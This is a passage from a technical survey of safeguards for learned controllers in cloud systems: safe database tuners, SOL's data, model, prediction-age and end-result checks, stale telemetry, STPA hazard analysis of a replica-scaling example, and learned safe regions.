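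Drawing configurations took under seven seconds even with rejection, which is trivial compared with the time needed to test one. The effect on the search mattered more, as CATune reached 18.8% higher throughput after 200 trials than the version with rejection. In a separate comparison, CATune improved throughput by 54% over an unconstrained tuner. A tuner that only penalised violations improved it by 38%, because it still spent trials on illegal configurations.

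These gains depend on the rules being correct. When Lan and colleagues added two false rules that a language model had produced while extracting limits from the documentation, final performance fell to 32% below that of the tuner with no rules. An operator should therefore have someone check each limit against the documentation before enforcing it.

### How often tuners made the database worse

Zhang, Tan and colleagues first ran two well-known tuners, OtterTune and CDBTune, on a MySQL database with an unchanging workload. Between 50% and 70% of the tuners' recommended configurations performed worse than the default.

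The researchers then ran a longer test with a constantly changing workload. Four tuners designed for use on a copy of the database adjusted 40 settings every three minutes for 20 hours, 400 times in all. Depending on the tuner and the workload, 22.2% to 97.8% of their configurations were unsafe. Several also caused system failures. One of the four, ResTune, was constrained by the same performance limit, but it had to try configurations beyond the limit to find it.

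Here, a configuration is "unsafe" if the database performs worse with it than with the default, so a 1% slowdown counts the same as a severe one. The figures measure how often users would have been better off without the tuner, and most of these cases were not outages.

The count also depends on which settings are treated as the default. Zhang, Tan and colleagues used settings chosen by experienced administrators, with a 13 GB buffer on a 16 GB machine. MySQL's own default buffer is 128 MB, which is much easier to outperform.

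### What the safe tuners changed

OnlineTune, which Zhang, Tan and colleagues designed for live databases, reduced the number of unsafe configurations by 91.0% to 99.5% in the same test and caused no system failures. It uses a statistical model that predicts the performance of each configuration, $\mu$, and the uncertainty of that prediction, $\sigma$. A configuration is eligible only if

$$\mu - \beta\sigma > \tau,$$

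where $\tau$ is the default performance and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose the default handles 1,000 transactions per second and $\beta$ is 2. A configuration with a prediction of 1,100 and an uncertainty of 60 fails the test, because its cautious estimate is 980. One with a prediction of 1,040 and an uncertainty of 10 passes at 1,020.

OnlineTune also searches close to the best configuration it has found, at first within about 5% of each setting's range. It widens the search after repeated successes and narrows it after repeated failures. Hand-written rules exclude other configurations, such as those whose buffers exceed the machine's memory. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, they found that the statistical test prevented far more unsafe configurations than the rules did. The rules still caught unsafe values for settings that the model handled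 badly, such as thread_concurrency.

This caution reduced performance only slightly. With an unchanging workload, OnlineTune improved performance on one benchmark by at most 17.0%, compared with 20.0% for a standard tuner, and took 176 trials instead of 74 to get close to the optimum. On the other two benchmarks, it found better configurations than the standard tuner.

If the model repeatedly favours a configuration that a rule forbids, OnlineTune eventually tries it, and relaxes the rule if such trials keep going well. This makes sense for a rule of thumb about buffer sizes, but not for the 64 GB limit on a live system, because a trial under light traffic would succeed and count towards relaxing the limit. Designers can set a different threshold for each rule, but OnlineTune should never test or relax a physical limit.

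OnlineTune also needs a safe configuration to start from and an estimate of the default performance for each workload. It avoids settings that require a restart, so it also avoids the startup failures that Lan and colleagues encountered. The tests used benchmarks and a recorded workload, so they don't show how OnlineTune would perform with real users.

Three years later, *Centrum* (2025) still gave OnlineTune as its example of a tuner that assesses the safety of configurations. Newer tuners have mostly tried to propose better configurations in the first place. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough*, built SysInsight, which uses a language model to work out from the database's source code what each setting does. It then tests these ideas and turns them into rules for when to change a setting and by how much. In sessions of 20 trials, it recommended only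 one configuration worse than the default on each of two benchmarks. The other tuners tried so many poor configurations that they lost performance overall. SysInsight also set the buffer to about half of memory, although the usual advice is 70–80%, and performed better.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that SysInsight is safer than OnlineTune, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues did not compare the two. They used MySQL's default as the baseline.

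AgenticDB, the tuner Yang and colleagues built, uses ordinary code to check each proposal for problems with names, units, ranges, hardware limits and known conflicts before applying it. In one case, a check that took less than a hundredth of a second avoided 90 seconds of applying, testing and undoing a bad configuration. Yang and colleagues describe individual cases and don't report how often the checks miss a problem.

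The checks did miss a conflict between two PostgreSQL settings. The language model proposed keeping only minimal detail in the database's log of changes while leaving on the processes that send this log to other servers. PostgreSQL cannot start with that combination. Yang and colleagues cite this conflict as a known danger, yet the proposal passed the checks and the database failed to restart. A recovery program read the error messages, restored a compatible setting and restarted the database. On a live system, users would have had no database in the meantime.

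## Acting on bad data, late decisions or a broken model

An action can be legal and within range but still wrong because something outside the policy has failed. If telemetry reports 250 requests per second when the ticket service is receiving 600, a sound policy may order only 5 replicas and overload the service. A filter that reads the same telemetry will approve the order.

In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) injected failures of this kind with and without a safeguard against each. SOL is a framework for building learned controllers that run on individual servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure servers already ran 77 kinds of small management program. None of them learned on the server, but the researchers judged that 35% could benefit from doing so. These programs have lower priority than customers' work and get very little processor time (1% in one example), so a busy server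 can delay them at any moment.

### SOL's two loops and four checks

SOL splits a controller into two independent loops. The model loop collects measurements, updates the model and issues predictions, each with an expiry time. The actuator loop acts on those predictions, and if no fresh one arrives within a set time, it takes a safe action. Learning needs much more processor time than acting, so a busy server can stall the model loop while the actuator loop continues to protect customers.

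Wang and colleagues built three controllers this way. One of them overclocks processors, which means running them above their normal speed. Every second it picks one of three speeds for a customer's virtual machine, learning by trial and error which programs benefit. It can't see inside the virtual machine, so it judges by the number of instructions the processor completes per second. SOL requires four checks, which take this form in the overclocking controller:

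| Check | Question | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Is the instruction count between zero and the most the processor can do? | Discard the reading |
| Model | Over the last ten seconds, did overclocking earn enough compared with the expected reward at normal speed? | Ignore the model's choices and use normal speed, apart from random exploration |
| Prediction age | Has an unexpired prediction arrived within five seconds? | Return to normal speed |
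| End result | Over the last 100 seconds, was the processor busy enough to benefit from extra speed? | Suspend overclocking |

Developers must also supply a clean-up command that stops the controller and restores the server's normal settings, even if the controller has crashed. An operator can run it without knowing how the controller works. These safeguards don't have to add much code. A controller that lends out idle processor cores took 1,900 lines in its original version and 1,990 in SOL with every check included.

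The researchers tested on one server and, for each of the four checks, chose faults it was designed to catch. Their results show how much harm these faults can do and whether the matching check limits it, but not how many real failures the checks would miss.

### Invalid and missing readings

In one test, Wang and colleagues made the overclocking controller's instruction counter return impossible values at random. On a workload that alternated between heavy computation and idleness, performance fell by 17% when 5% of readings were bad. The data check prevented any loss.

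So few bad readings can do so much damage because a learner retains their effect. If a running estimate like the one in the Q-learning example stands at the true value of 1, one false reading of 100 raises it to

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10.9.$$

It then takes 44 correct readings to bring the estimate back within 0.1 of the true value. If 5% of readings are false, the next false one arrives after about 20, usually before the estimate has recovered.

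A policy that has stopped learning may tolerate false readings better than one that is still learning. In a simulation, Khilji and colleagues slightly distorted the inputs of a trained job scheduler in the way most likely to change its decisions. The scheduler's preferred action changed in about 70% of states, but its lead over a hand-written scheduler fell only from 24.5 to 23.6 on their measure of delay. They tested whether this was because many actions are nearly equivalent, but found no support for that explanation.

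The impossible values in the SOL test were also the easiest kind to catch. A counter that reports half the true figure would pass a range check. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, found two less obvious gaps when they injected faults into new AI hardware that repairs itself. In one test, they lowered a temperature sensor's alarm threshold, which triggered a false critical alert, and the monitoring software accepted it without checking the live temperature. In another, they simulated a circuit-board fault that made some sensors disappear. The health checker examined only sensors that returned data, so it raised no alarm. The system used ordinary automation, but a learned controller that relied on the same monitoring would have the same gaps. A data check therefore needs a list of the readings it expects,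 as well as a range for each.

The simplest substitute for a missing reading is the last known value, but using it can be dangerous. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) gives the example of an optical link whose alarm signal has stopped arriving. If the controller assumes the link is still healthy, it may send traffic over a failing link and cause an outage. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* recommends a separate rule for each measurement. If the reading for spare power is missing, the controller can assume a cautious lower bound. For water use, which changes slowly, it can use the latest reading with a wider margin of error. The link alarm has no safe substitute, so the controller should wait for fresh data.

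A telemetry source that stops completely is easier to detect than one that keeps running but repeats an old value. *Solyx AI Grid* (2026) describes a system that routes requests among GPU clusters. In nine test configurations, its developers killed the program that reports hardware measurements while the system was under load. The router switched to its remaining signals in 824 milliseconds on average, and 99.90% of requests succeeded. The test did not cover a program that repeats old values.

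### Accurate readings that mislead

A reading can be accurate but no longer indicate what the controller uses it to measure. In *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities*, Park (2026) injected five-minute faults into virtual machines on Amazon's cloud while the ordinary workload continued, then calculated how Kubernetes-style scaling rules would have responded to the measurements.

A network fault that added 200 milliseconds of delay left programs waiting for data, so processor use fell. On two machine types, the rules recommended 16.7% less capacity than without the fault. A disk fault raised processor use so much that the rules recommended over 140% more capacity on one large machine type. In both cases, the measurements were within their normal ranges. Comparing several measurements would help distinguish the network fault from a drop in demand, because low processor use with rising response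 times suggests that programs are waiting. Park did not carry out the scaling decisions or test a learned controller, but a policy trained only on fault-free data would have no examples of faults from which to learn this distinction.

The controller's own earlier actions can mislead it in a similar way. SOL's second controller lends a customer's idle processor cores to other jobs and has to return them before the customer needs them. Every 25 milliseconds, it predicts how many cores the customer will need next. However, it can measure only how many the customer uses:

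$$\text{measured use} = \min(\text{demand},\ \text{cores available}).$$

If the customer needs six cores and the controller has left four, measured usage is four. A model that learns from this reading will predict four again, and the next reading will appear to confirm the prediction. Full utilisation therefore doesn't show whether the customer needed exactly four cores or many more.

SOL's data check discards every reading taken while the customer was using all the available cores. Without this check, the 99th-percentile response time rose by as much as 40% on two workloads, image recognition and translation. With it, the increase was well under 10%, the limit the controller's original designers considered acceptable.

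Discarding these readings also removes the busiest moments from the training data, so the model may still underestimate peaks. The time the customer's programs spend waiting for a core is a better measurement, because it rises with unmet demand. SOL uses this waiting time for the end-result check. The ticket service has the same problem when 600 requests arrive per second and its 5 replicas complete only 500. A controller that measures load by completed requests will underestimate it by 100 requests per second, so it should count arrivals instead.

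The way SOL's third controller takes measurements can give it misleading data. The controller moves rarely used memory to a slower, cheaper tier, and finds it by scanning markers that show whether a program has touched each page since the last scan. For a page in constant use, scanning every 300 milliseconds records 32 uses in 9.6 seconds, while a single scan at the end records one. Frequent scanning slows customers' programs, so the controller learns to scan some regions less often, which can make busy memory look idle.

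To detect this, the model check scans a random 10% of regions at the highest rate and compares the results with what slower scans would have found. If the slower scans miss more than a quarter of accesses, the controller stops using the model and proposes moving only the coldest 5% of regions to the slower tier. The extra scanning adds overhead, but it gives the controller evidence that doesn't depend on the model's output.

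### Decisions that arrive late

Even a correct prediction can cause harm if the controller acts on it after conditions have changed. Wang and colleagues stalled the overclocking controller's model loop for 30 seconds just as a batch of work finished. A version that waited for the next prediction kept the idle processor overclocked and used 36% more power. SOL's version stopped waiting after five seconds and returned the processor to normal speed, which limited the extra power to 3%.

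The core-lending controller has much less time, because a one-second delay spans 40 of its prediction periods. When the delay coincided with rising demand, response times rose by up to 30% in the version that waited. SOL's version returned all the cores to the customer after at most 100 milliseconds, which reduced the effect on response times by up to a factor of three.

How old a prediction can safely be depends on how much spare capacity the service has. If the load can grow by $g$ requests per second each second, spare capacity is $S$, and new replicas take $t_{\text{start}}$ seconds to start, then the controller can act on information no older than

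$$T = \frac{S}{g} - t_{\text{start}}.$$

A learned controller needs fresher information as it removes idle capacity. Suppose the ticket service's load can grow by 5 requests per second each second, and replicas take 60 seconds to start. With 10 replicas and a load of 600 requests per second, the service can handle another 400, so $T$ is 20 seconds. With 7 replicas it can handle only another 100, so $T$ is −40 seconds. Even instant telemetry would then be too late, and the service would need a forecast at least 40 seconds ahead.

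The result of an age check can go out of date before a program acts on it. Amazon Web Services reported that during its October 2025 outage, a delayed program overwrote a newer plan for directing traffic to a database service with an old one. The program had checked that its plan was newer than the previous one, but only when it started, and another program applied a much newer plan before it wrote its own. The system receiving the plans could prevent this by recording the number of the latest plan and rejecting any plan with a lower number. The check and the change would then happen together, so the result could not go out of date.

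Khilji and colleagues tested three learned controllers in simulation and found that, at the delay they had chosen, late telemetry did not hurt any of them more than it hurt rule-based controllers. They had predicted that it would. With telemetry 10 seconds late, a simple threshold autoscaler swung between its minimum and maximum number of replicas, while a learned autoscaler did far better, with a cost score 965 units lower.

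Most of that advantage came from the weakness of the threshold autoscaler. Against a controller modelled on the Kubernetes autoscaler, which waits five minutes before scaling down, the learned autoscaler's lead shrank to 23 units. The Kubernetes-style controller was cheaper than the learned one when telemetry was not delayed, and also when telemetry was delayed but its target utilisation was raised from 50% to 60% or more. In these tests, safeguards against overreacting made more difference than whether the policy was learned. An operator testing a learned controller under delayed telemetry should therefore compare it with the rule-based controller that would otherwise run the service.

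### A model that has silently become wrong

A broken model can keep producing timely, legal predictions from valid data. Wang and colleagues forced the overclocking model to choose the highest speed every time. On a workload limited by its disk, which gains nothing from a faster processor, power use rose by 268% without the model check and by 18% with it.

The same broken model produced good results on another workload, which always benefits from overclocking. An operator watching only that workload would have seen no sign of a fault until the workload changed. Detecting the fault earlier requires a check that compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes.

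Saxena and colleagues demonstrated such a check on LinnOS, which predicts whether each request to a solid-state drive will be fast or slow. If LinnOS predicts a slow response, the system sends the request to another drive that holds the same data. LinnOS learns what counts as slow from its training workload, so its predictions can be wrong when the workload changes. The most obvious error is a "false submit", in which LinnOS predicts a fast response but the request is slow.

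Saxena and colleagues added a rule that checks the false-submit rate every second and switches the model off if the rate exceeds 5%. In their demonstration, LinnOS exceeded the limit partway through the run, and the system returned to its default behaviour. Average response times then fell below those of LinnOS without the rule. This shows that a few lines of code can limit this kind of failure, but they report the improvement only in a graph of a single example and don't state its size.

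This check also misses the opposite error. When the model wrongly predicts a slow response, the request goes to the other drive, so the first drive's response time is never measured. *Predicting, Fast and Slow* (Bogdan, 2026) measured both errors in Heimdall, a later controller of the same kind, by replaying recorded workloads and sending every request to the same drive. In the median workload, Heimdall predicted slow responses for 52% of reads, although only 30% were slow. Wrong predictions of slowness made up 73% of its errors, and a limit on false submits would count none of them. The operator of a live system could detect them by still sending the first drive a small random share of the reads predicted to be slow.

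Heimdall's accuracy was 81–90% in testing on the 12 workloads published with it, but when Bogdan ran it on the same workloads as it would run in production, it misjudged 27–67% of reads. The test had removed some records as noise and randomly mixed the training and test data. It had also described each read using the timings of the three requests submitted before it, even if they had not finished, whereas a live controller has timings only for finished requests. The training labels were also biased because they marked whole periods as slow, including the fast reads within them.

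One proposed remedy is to have the controller estimate how uncertain each prediction is, reject the uncertain ones and use a safe fallback instead. *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) proposed this approach, tested it on server provisioning, cluster management and storage, and found that the best way to estimate uncertainty depends on the task.

Bogdan tested nine such estimators on Heimdall by measuring how often each gave a wrong prediction a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. The median rates were between 46% and 52%, and guessing would achieve 50%. The estimators failed because Heimdall's errors came mostly from a consistent bias towards predicting slowness. A biased model can make wrong predictions with high confidence on familiar inputs, so its confidence doesn't reveal the error.

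A simple record of recent results did better. Bogdan grouped reads by features such as their size and the amount of work already waiting at the drive. For each group, the record keeps an estimate $q$ of how often reads are slow, and updates it after every read:

$$q \leftarrow q + \frac{y-q}{64},$$

where $y$ is 1 if the read was slow and 0 if it was fast. This record gave wrong predictions the higher score 68% of the time. It also predicted slow reads better than Heimdall did, without any training. The advantage did not carry over to two other learned controllers, where the record did worse than a standard confidence measure on one and only slightly better on the other. An operator should therefore test whether an uncertainty estimator finds a particular controller's actual mistakes before relying on it.

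### Why a check on results acts late

Monitoring the service that users receive catches faults nobody foresaw, so SOL keeps it as a last line of defence. It can't replace checks on data and predictions, because it can respond only after users have begun to suffer, and usually some time after that.

Part of the delay is deliberate. The overclocking controller's end-result check uses the 90th percentile of processor activity over 100 seconds so that a short pause doesn't trigger it. When a busy program goes idle, the percentile stays high until the program has been idle for about 90 seconds. The 30-second stall described above would have ended before this check responded, whereas the prediction-age check acted after five seconds. With a shorter window, the end-result check would respond sooner but would also suspend overclocking during harmless pauses.

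A model that stays wrong can keep the memory controller from meeting its SLO, which was to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in the fast tier. Wang and colleagues tested the controller on a deliberately difficult workload that repeatedly ran for 150 seconds and then slept for 80 seconds. The controller met the SLO 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% of the time with all of them.

Used alone, the end-result check corrected isolated violations immediately by moving the 100 busiest regions back to fast memory. When the model later made poor predictions for several rounds in a row, recovery from the resulting violation took minutes. The model check prevented that violation by blocking the predictions before the controller acted on them.

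Besides response times and errors, the fallback controller in *Slant* (2026), a system for routing traffic between microservices, watches for signals that give earlier warning: memory nearing its limit, CPU throttling and sudden growth in disk queues. For response times, it compares the current value with a moving average and flags a difference above a threshold such as 50%. This suits services with different normal speeds, but a gradual slowdown can raise the average along with the current value and never trigger the flag. A fixed limit based on the service-level objective (SLO) would catch such a slowdown.

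A measurement can also be too insensitive to reveal a fault. Bogdan replayed workloads on a pair of drives that sent a second copy of any read that took too long. The method used to choose which of Heimdall's predictions to distrust made little difference to the slowest 0.1% of reads. Even a method that used a record of which predictions had been wrong in an earlier replay improved on the best of the others by at most 13%. The second copies were already limiting the damage, so response times were a poor test of whether the model or its check was working.

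When several controllers share a server, a poor result alone isn't enough to tell which one caused it. If response times rise, the cause could be the controller that lends out cores, the one that moves memory or both together. Saxena and colleagues criticise SOL for tying its checks to individual controllers, because this makes it hard to enforce goals that depend on several of them, such as fair treatment of all programs. They propose checks on the whole system instead, but warn that these can interfere with one another. Correcting one violation may cause another, and the system can then swing between the two.

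## Identifying harmful actions before the controller runs

Engineers usually learn about a harmful action from an outage or a failed experiment. Someone should look for such actions on paper before an operator connects a learned controller to a live system, and can do so using a distinction drawn by Khilji and colleagues. A controller acts by calling a control interface, such as that of Kubernetes, and the interface's designers fixed each call's precondition, cost and immediate effect in advance. For example, no controller can remove a replica when none exist, or place one on a machine without room. The later effects of a call depend on queues, competition for hardware and customers' behaviour, so a model of them has to be learned from data. Most learned controllers are trained without this distinction and learn even the rules that are already in the interface's documentation.

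An engineer can use the documentation to list every command, but identifying the situations in which those commands do harm depends on what people know about the system. For example, an engineer can tell from the documentation that removing three of the ticket service's 10 replicas leaves seven, but not whether seven are enough.

The work has four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid.
2. List every command the controller can issue.
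3. Ask when each command, given or withheld, would lead to one of those losses.
4. Record a condition that an automatic check could read.

### Which controllers to study first

Khilji and colleagues sort the usual tasks for learned controllers by how long an action takes to show its effect, how easily an operator can reverse it, and how much damage a wrong action can do.

| Task | Delay before the effect shows | Reversibility | Risk |
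|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing load between replicas | Seconds | High | Low |
| Scaling a service up or down | Seconds to minutes | Partial | Medium |
| Dividing resources among jobs | Seconds to minutes | Partial | High |
| Placing services on machines and moving them | Minutes to hours | Low | High |
| Adjusting many settings at once to meet an SLO | Variable | Very low | Very high |

Slow feedback and poor reversibility make each other worse. If a controller decides every 30 seconds and a bad placement takes an hour to show, it can make 120 more decisions before anyone sees a problem.

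The ratings are judgements about whole classes, and commands within a class differ. Scaling is rated medium, but it includes both adding a replica, which mostly costs money, and cutting a job's memory, which can kill the job. The table helps an operator decide which controller to examine first, but each command needs its own rating. Khilji and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning has its most credible results in load balancing and simple scaling, where hand-written rules already work well. Teams seeking larger gains elsewhere will generally face slower feedback and actions that are harder to undo.

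### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a pencil-and-paper method for finding the situations in which a command causes harm. Safety engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and medicine have used it for more than ten years. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) bases the method on the view that accidents come from inadequate control of a system, whether or not a part breaks.

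*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) gives an example from Google Maps. An outside company sends Google successive snapshots of closed roads. The software compares each snapshot with the previous one and sends only the differences to the map. If the command to close 25th Street gets lost, the next snapshot still lists the closure, so the software finds no difference and never sends the command again. Drivers continue to see an open street, although every component has worked as designed. The engineers found this flaw in 26 hours of work, before it caused an incident, and they estimate that dealing with it in production would have taken months. A learned controller has the same flaw if it compares its new order with its last order instead of with the number of replicas running.

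An STPA analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. For the ticket service, these might be that customers can't buy tickets, that the company loses its sales records, or that someone pays twice. The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss if conditions outside the operator's control are bad enough. For example, "capacity is below the load" is a hazard, but "the service runs on fewer than 10 replicas" is not, because the controller is supposed to bring that about. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it doesn't specify what has to be prevented, and suggest grouping hazards if there are more than seven to ten.

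The operator next draws a diagram showing what each controller commands and which measurements it receives. The diagram should include every controller that can affect the service, such as the tool that installs new releases and the engineers who can make changes by hand. The operator has to list every command the controller's credentials permit, not just those its intended task requires, as the deletion at PocketOS showed. An agent with a command line can issue an unlimited number of different commands, so the operator has to narrow its interface before the analysis can succeed.

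The analyst then takes each command and looks for unsafe control actions, of which Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds:

- **Not given:** the controller withholds a command that the situation requires.
- **Given:** the command itself leads to a hazard, perhaps because the amount or direction is wrong.
- **Wrong time or order:** a suitable command comes too early, too late or out of sequence.
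- **Wrong duration:** a continuing action stops too soon or goes on too long.

Every entry needs a situation. If a command were harmful in all situations, the designers would have left it out.

### Removing replicas from the ticket service

The table applies all four kinds to one command, "remove replicas". The last column is an addition to STPA's own table to help whoever writes the filter.

| Kind | Situation | Harm | Condition a check can read |
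|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The database moves to a smaller server that accepts 400 connections, while 14 replicas need 40 each | The replicas need 560 connections, so some purchases fail | Replicas × 40 is at most the database's current limit |
| Given | The load is 600 and the controller removes 5 of 10 replicas | Capacity falls to 500 and a queue grows | Arrivals per second, plus a margin, are below remaining replicas × 100 |
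| Given | At night, the controller removes two of four replicas and leaves both survivors in one data centre | A failure in that data centre stops all sales | The remaining replicas are in at least two data centres |
| Wrong order | The controller removes old replicas before their replacements are ready | Capacity drops until the new ones start | Enough replicas pass a test request |
| Too early | The controller removes replicas at 9:59 and a popular sale opens at 10:00 | New replicas arrive too late | The next sale is further away than the start-up time |
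| Too long | The controller starts removing one replica a minute, then stalls | After five minutes, 5 of 10 replicas remain | The controller has renewed the instruction within the last minute |

Duration matters only for actions that continue. A single order to remove three replicas has no duration, so the last row describes a gradual reduction that runs until the controller stops it.

A safety filter checks the commands a controller proposes, so it has nothing to check when the controller issues no command. One remedy is to require the controller to output a total at every decision, even when the total is unchanged. The filter can then change "keep 14" to "keep 10". A timer is still needed to detect a controller that has stopped altogether.

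The row about the 10 o'clock sale exposes a gap in the telemetry. An ordinary autoscaler doesn't read the sales calendar, so the filter can't enforce the condition until someone connects the calendar to it. Such gaps are easy to fix before the controller runs.

Leveson and Thomas insist that the situation describe the true state of the system. "The controller removes replicas when it wrongly believes the load is low" would be a mistake in that column, because the belief is a cause of the action. A check, however, can read only measurements. Let $U_a$ be the set of states in which command $a$ leads to a hazard, and let $X(z)$ be every true state that could lie behind telemetry $z$. The check may allow $a$ only if

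$$X(z) \cap U_a = \varnothing.$$

Suppose the telemetry is two minutes old and shows a load of 600 requests per second, and the load can rise by one request per second each second. The true load could now be 720. Seven replicas can serve only 700, so the check must require eight.

STPA ends with the question of why an unsafe action might happen. The analyst looks in four places, which for the ticket service could yield these answers:

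- **The controller:** the policy halves the replicas at random while exploring.
- **The measurements:** the telemetry reports 250 requests per second when 600 arrive.
- **The path of the command:** the confirmation of "remove three" gets lost, the controller repeats the order, and the service goes from 10 replicas to 7 and then to 4.
- **The controlled system:** seven replicas are running, but a new release has cut what each one can serve.

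These causes need different fixes. A filter that reads the same telemetry as the controller can stop the random halving, but it will approve a cut based on the false load figure. The repeated order does no harm if the command is "run seven" instead of "remove three".

### Google's analysis of its quota automation

Google first used STPA in 2020. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes how its engineers applied the method to the rightsizer, the program behind the 2021 quota outage.

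Reducing a service's quota is unsafe when the new quota is below what the service needs, so the rightsizer must not cut a quota below current need. The engineers then looked for ways the rightsizer could violate this requirement and quickly found one in the usage figure, which came from several data collectors through a complicated calculation. If that figure was too low, the rightsizer would shrink the quota to match, even though it was working as designed.

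Until then, the engineers had concentrated on the algorithm that set the quota and understood its input measurements less well. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report the same imbalance in other systems they analysed. The improvements they found involved redesigning parts of the infrastructure that had seemed unrelated to the rightsizer. The rightsizer followed fixed rules, but the analysis would have worked for a learned policy too, because this finding didn't depend on how the rightsizer calculated a quota. A team that tests only the policy may miss problems elsewhere in the system.

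The case also shows why it is useful to separate hazards from losses. The hazard existed for weeks before the loss, while the excessive quota cut was pending. During that time, an alert comparing the pending quota with an independent measure of usage could have prevented the outage.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems have found hundreds of scenarios, and that each analysis took engineer-weeks. That is little effort compared with the harm from a large outage. But they don't say how many of the scenarios would have caused a large outage, how many dangerous scenarios the analyses missed, or whether the study of the rightsizer came before the 2021 outage. The published accounts also come from Google staff who teach or promote the method.

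How well STPA works depends heavily on the people who use it. Google reports that in a two-day course, it was hard to teach participants to draw a useful control structure, especially to choose the right level of detail. Seven people each brought a different system, and they needed more practice and expert guidance than the course could give. An operator who tries STPA for the first time on a learned controller will probably need help.

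### Incidents, simulations and formal models

Past incidents include situations that nobody would have imagined, and they show that the harm is real. However, as Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out, they don't necessarily help with failures that have never happened, and a company that prevents failures well has few to learn from. Past incidents cover even fewer of the possible failures of a new learned controller, because it can take actions that the old rules never took.

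Engineers can test the missing cases in a simulator. Testing every combination of 20 replica counts, 41 load levels and five sizes of cut takes 4,100 short runs, which would show the replica counts and loads at which each cut starts to build a queue. However, Khilji and colleagues note that current benchmarks leave out component failures, so these runs would miss cuts that do harm only when a machine fails.

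Replaying recorded traffic gives a realistic load, but it can make a dangerous cut in replicas look safe because the recorded customers don't react to the controller. A recording of the ticket service with 10 replicas contains 600 requests per second and few retries. Replaying it with 5 replicas still produces 600 requests per second, whereas real customers would retry and could double the load.

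With a formal model, a program can calculate the risk of every action in every modelled state. Traditional shields require the probability of each action's outcomes in advance. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues estimates these probabilities from data and requires only a list of the states that can follow each action. Suppose the data put an action's risk of reaching an unsafe state between 10% and 30%, and the operator accepts a risk of up to 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action until more data narrow the range, while an optimistic one allows it.

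The hard part of modelling a cloud service is often knowing what outcomes an action can have. If the modeller doesn't know that a restart empties the cache, the model omits that outcome, and no amount of data will raise its estimated probability above zero. Saxena and colleagues also note that models of an operating system are difficult to build and only approximate its behaviour, so operators still need to monitor the running system.

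### Safe regions learned from data

Another approach is to learn the safe settings from the system itself. In *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) do this for the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the core. The operator sets requirements for the network, such as a maximum delay. The safe region is the set of processor, memory and bandwidth allocations that meet these requirements with at least a chosen probability $\delta$.

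The method, called COL, first collects measurements from the network without changing anything. It combines them with a map of which variables influence which others. For the network in the study, the map contains 220 variables and 367 links. Operators of the ticket service add replicas when the load is high, so in their records, responses are slower when there are more replicas. Learning from these records without the map could lead to the false conclusion that replicas slow the service down.

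COL then tests new settings, choosing those that promise the most information for their cost. It limits these tests to the estimated safe region,

$$\hat S = \{\,u : m(u) - \kappa(u) \ge \delta\,\},$$

where $m(u)$ is the predicted probability that setting $u$ meets the requirements and $\kappa(u)$ is a margin for uncertainty. If $\delta$ is 0.8, a setting with a prediction of 0.9 and a margin of 0.15 stays outside. More data nearby can shrink the margin and let it in, so the region grows gradually from what is already known.

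In a small simulation of servers that had to respond within 50 milliseconds, COL tried about six unsafe settings before its estimate of the safe region settled, while two constrained reinforcement learning algorithms each tried more than 60,000. When the load rose and the safe region moved, COL tried about 20, and the other two tried roughly 23,000 and 64,000. The comparison favors COL because the other algorithms were looking for a policy that used few resources rather than a map of the safe region. On a 5G test network, COL needed up to ten times fewer observations than methods that ignored the causal links.

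In the simulation, a setting counted as safe if it met the time limit with a probability of only 80%, while the ticket service promises 99%. The guarantee for the region as a whole also held with a probability of 80%. Hammar and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter $\delta$ lowers the confidence the method can reach in practice. Their guarantee also assumes a correct map and a system that doesn't change over time.

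Hammar and colleagues note that the tests can run on a copy of the network, away from users, and six mistakes may be acceptable when each one briefly slows a service. No mistake is acceptable with an irreversible command, such as deleting a database. Learned regions are therefore best suited to estimating quantities, such as how much processor time a service needs at a given load, after an engineer has excluded the commands that nobody should test.

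### Six properties as a completeness check

STPA goes through the commands one at a time, so it can miss faults in the policy as a whole. Saxena and colleagues list six properties that a learned policy in an operating system should have, which an analyst can use to look for gaps:

- **Inputs:** the policy's measurements resemble those in its training data.
- **Outputs:** similar inputs lead to similar decisions, and every decision is within legal bounds.
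- **System behaviour:** the decisions perform well enough, for instance better than random choices. Running the policy costs less than it gains. The system still meets general goals such as fairness and not leaving any task waiting indefinitely.

The replica table omits several items on this list. It has no row for a festival announcement that brings traffic unlike any in the training data. It also doesn't cover a policy that orders 10 replicas at a load of 600 and 7 at a load of 601, or one that uses more processor time than it saves. If the same controller also manages the refund service, the table wouldn't show that refunds are waiting while ticket sales get all the hardware.

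The six properties also have gaps, since none deals specifically with a correct command that arrives too late, or one that nobody can undo. Saxena and colleagues are too optimistic in expecting checks on all three groups to promptly detect any problem with a policy. Their own check on LinnOS counted only one of its two kinds of wrong prediction. An analyst should use both lists.

### Hazards between separately configured layers

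Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete". This is logically plausible, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in content, timing or duration. But an analyst using these categories can still miss some situations.

*Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners* (Tsai, 2026) shows how easy it is to miss hazards when several layers of software share control. Tsai studied systems that run AI models for many customers, where one layer enforces quotas, another assigns graphics processors (GPUs), a third ranks incoming requests, and a fourth runs the model. The paper collects eight hazards in which each layer's configuration is valid by itself but the combination surprises the operator.

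| Where the layers meet | What happens | Evidence |
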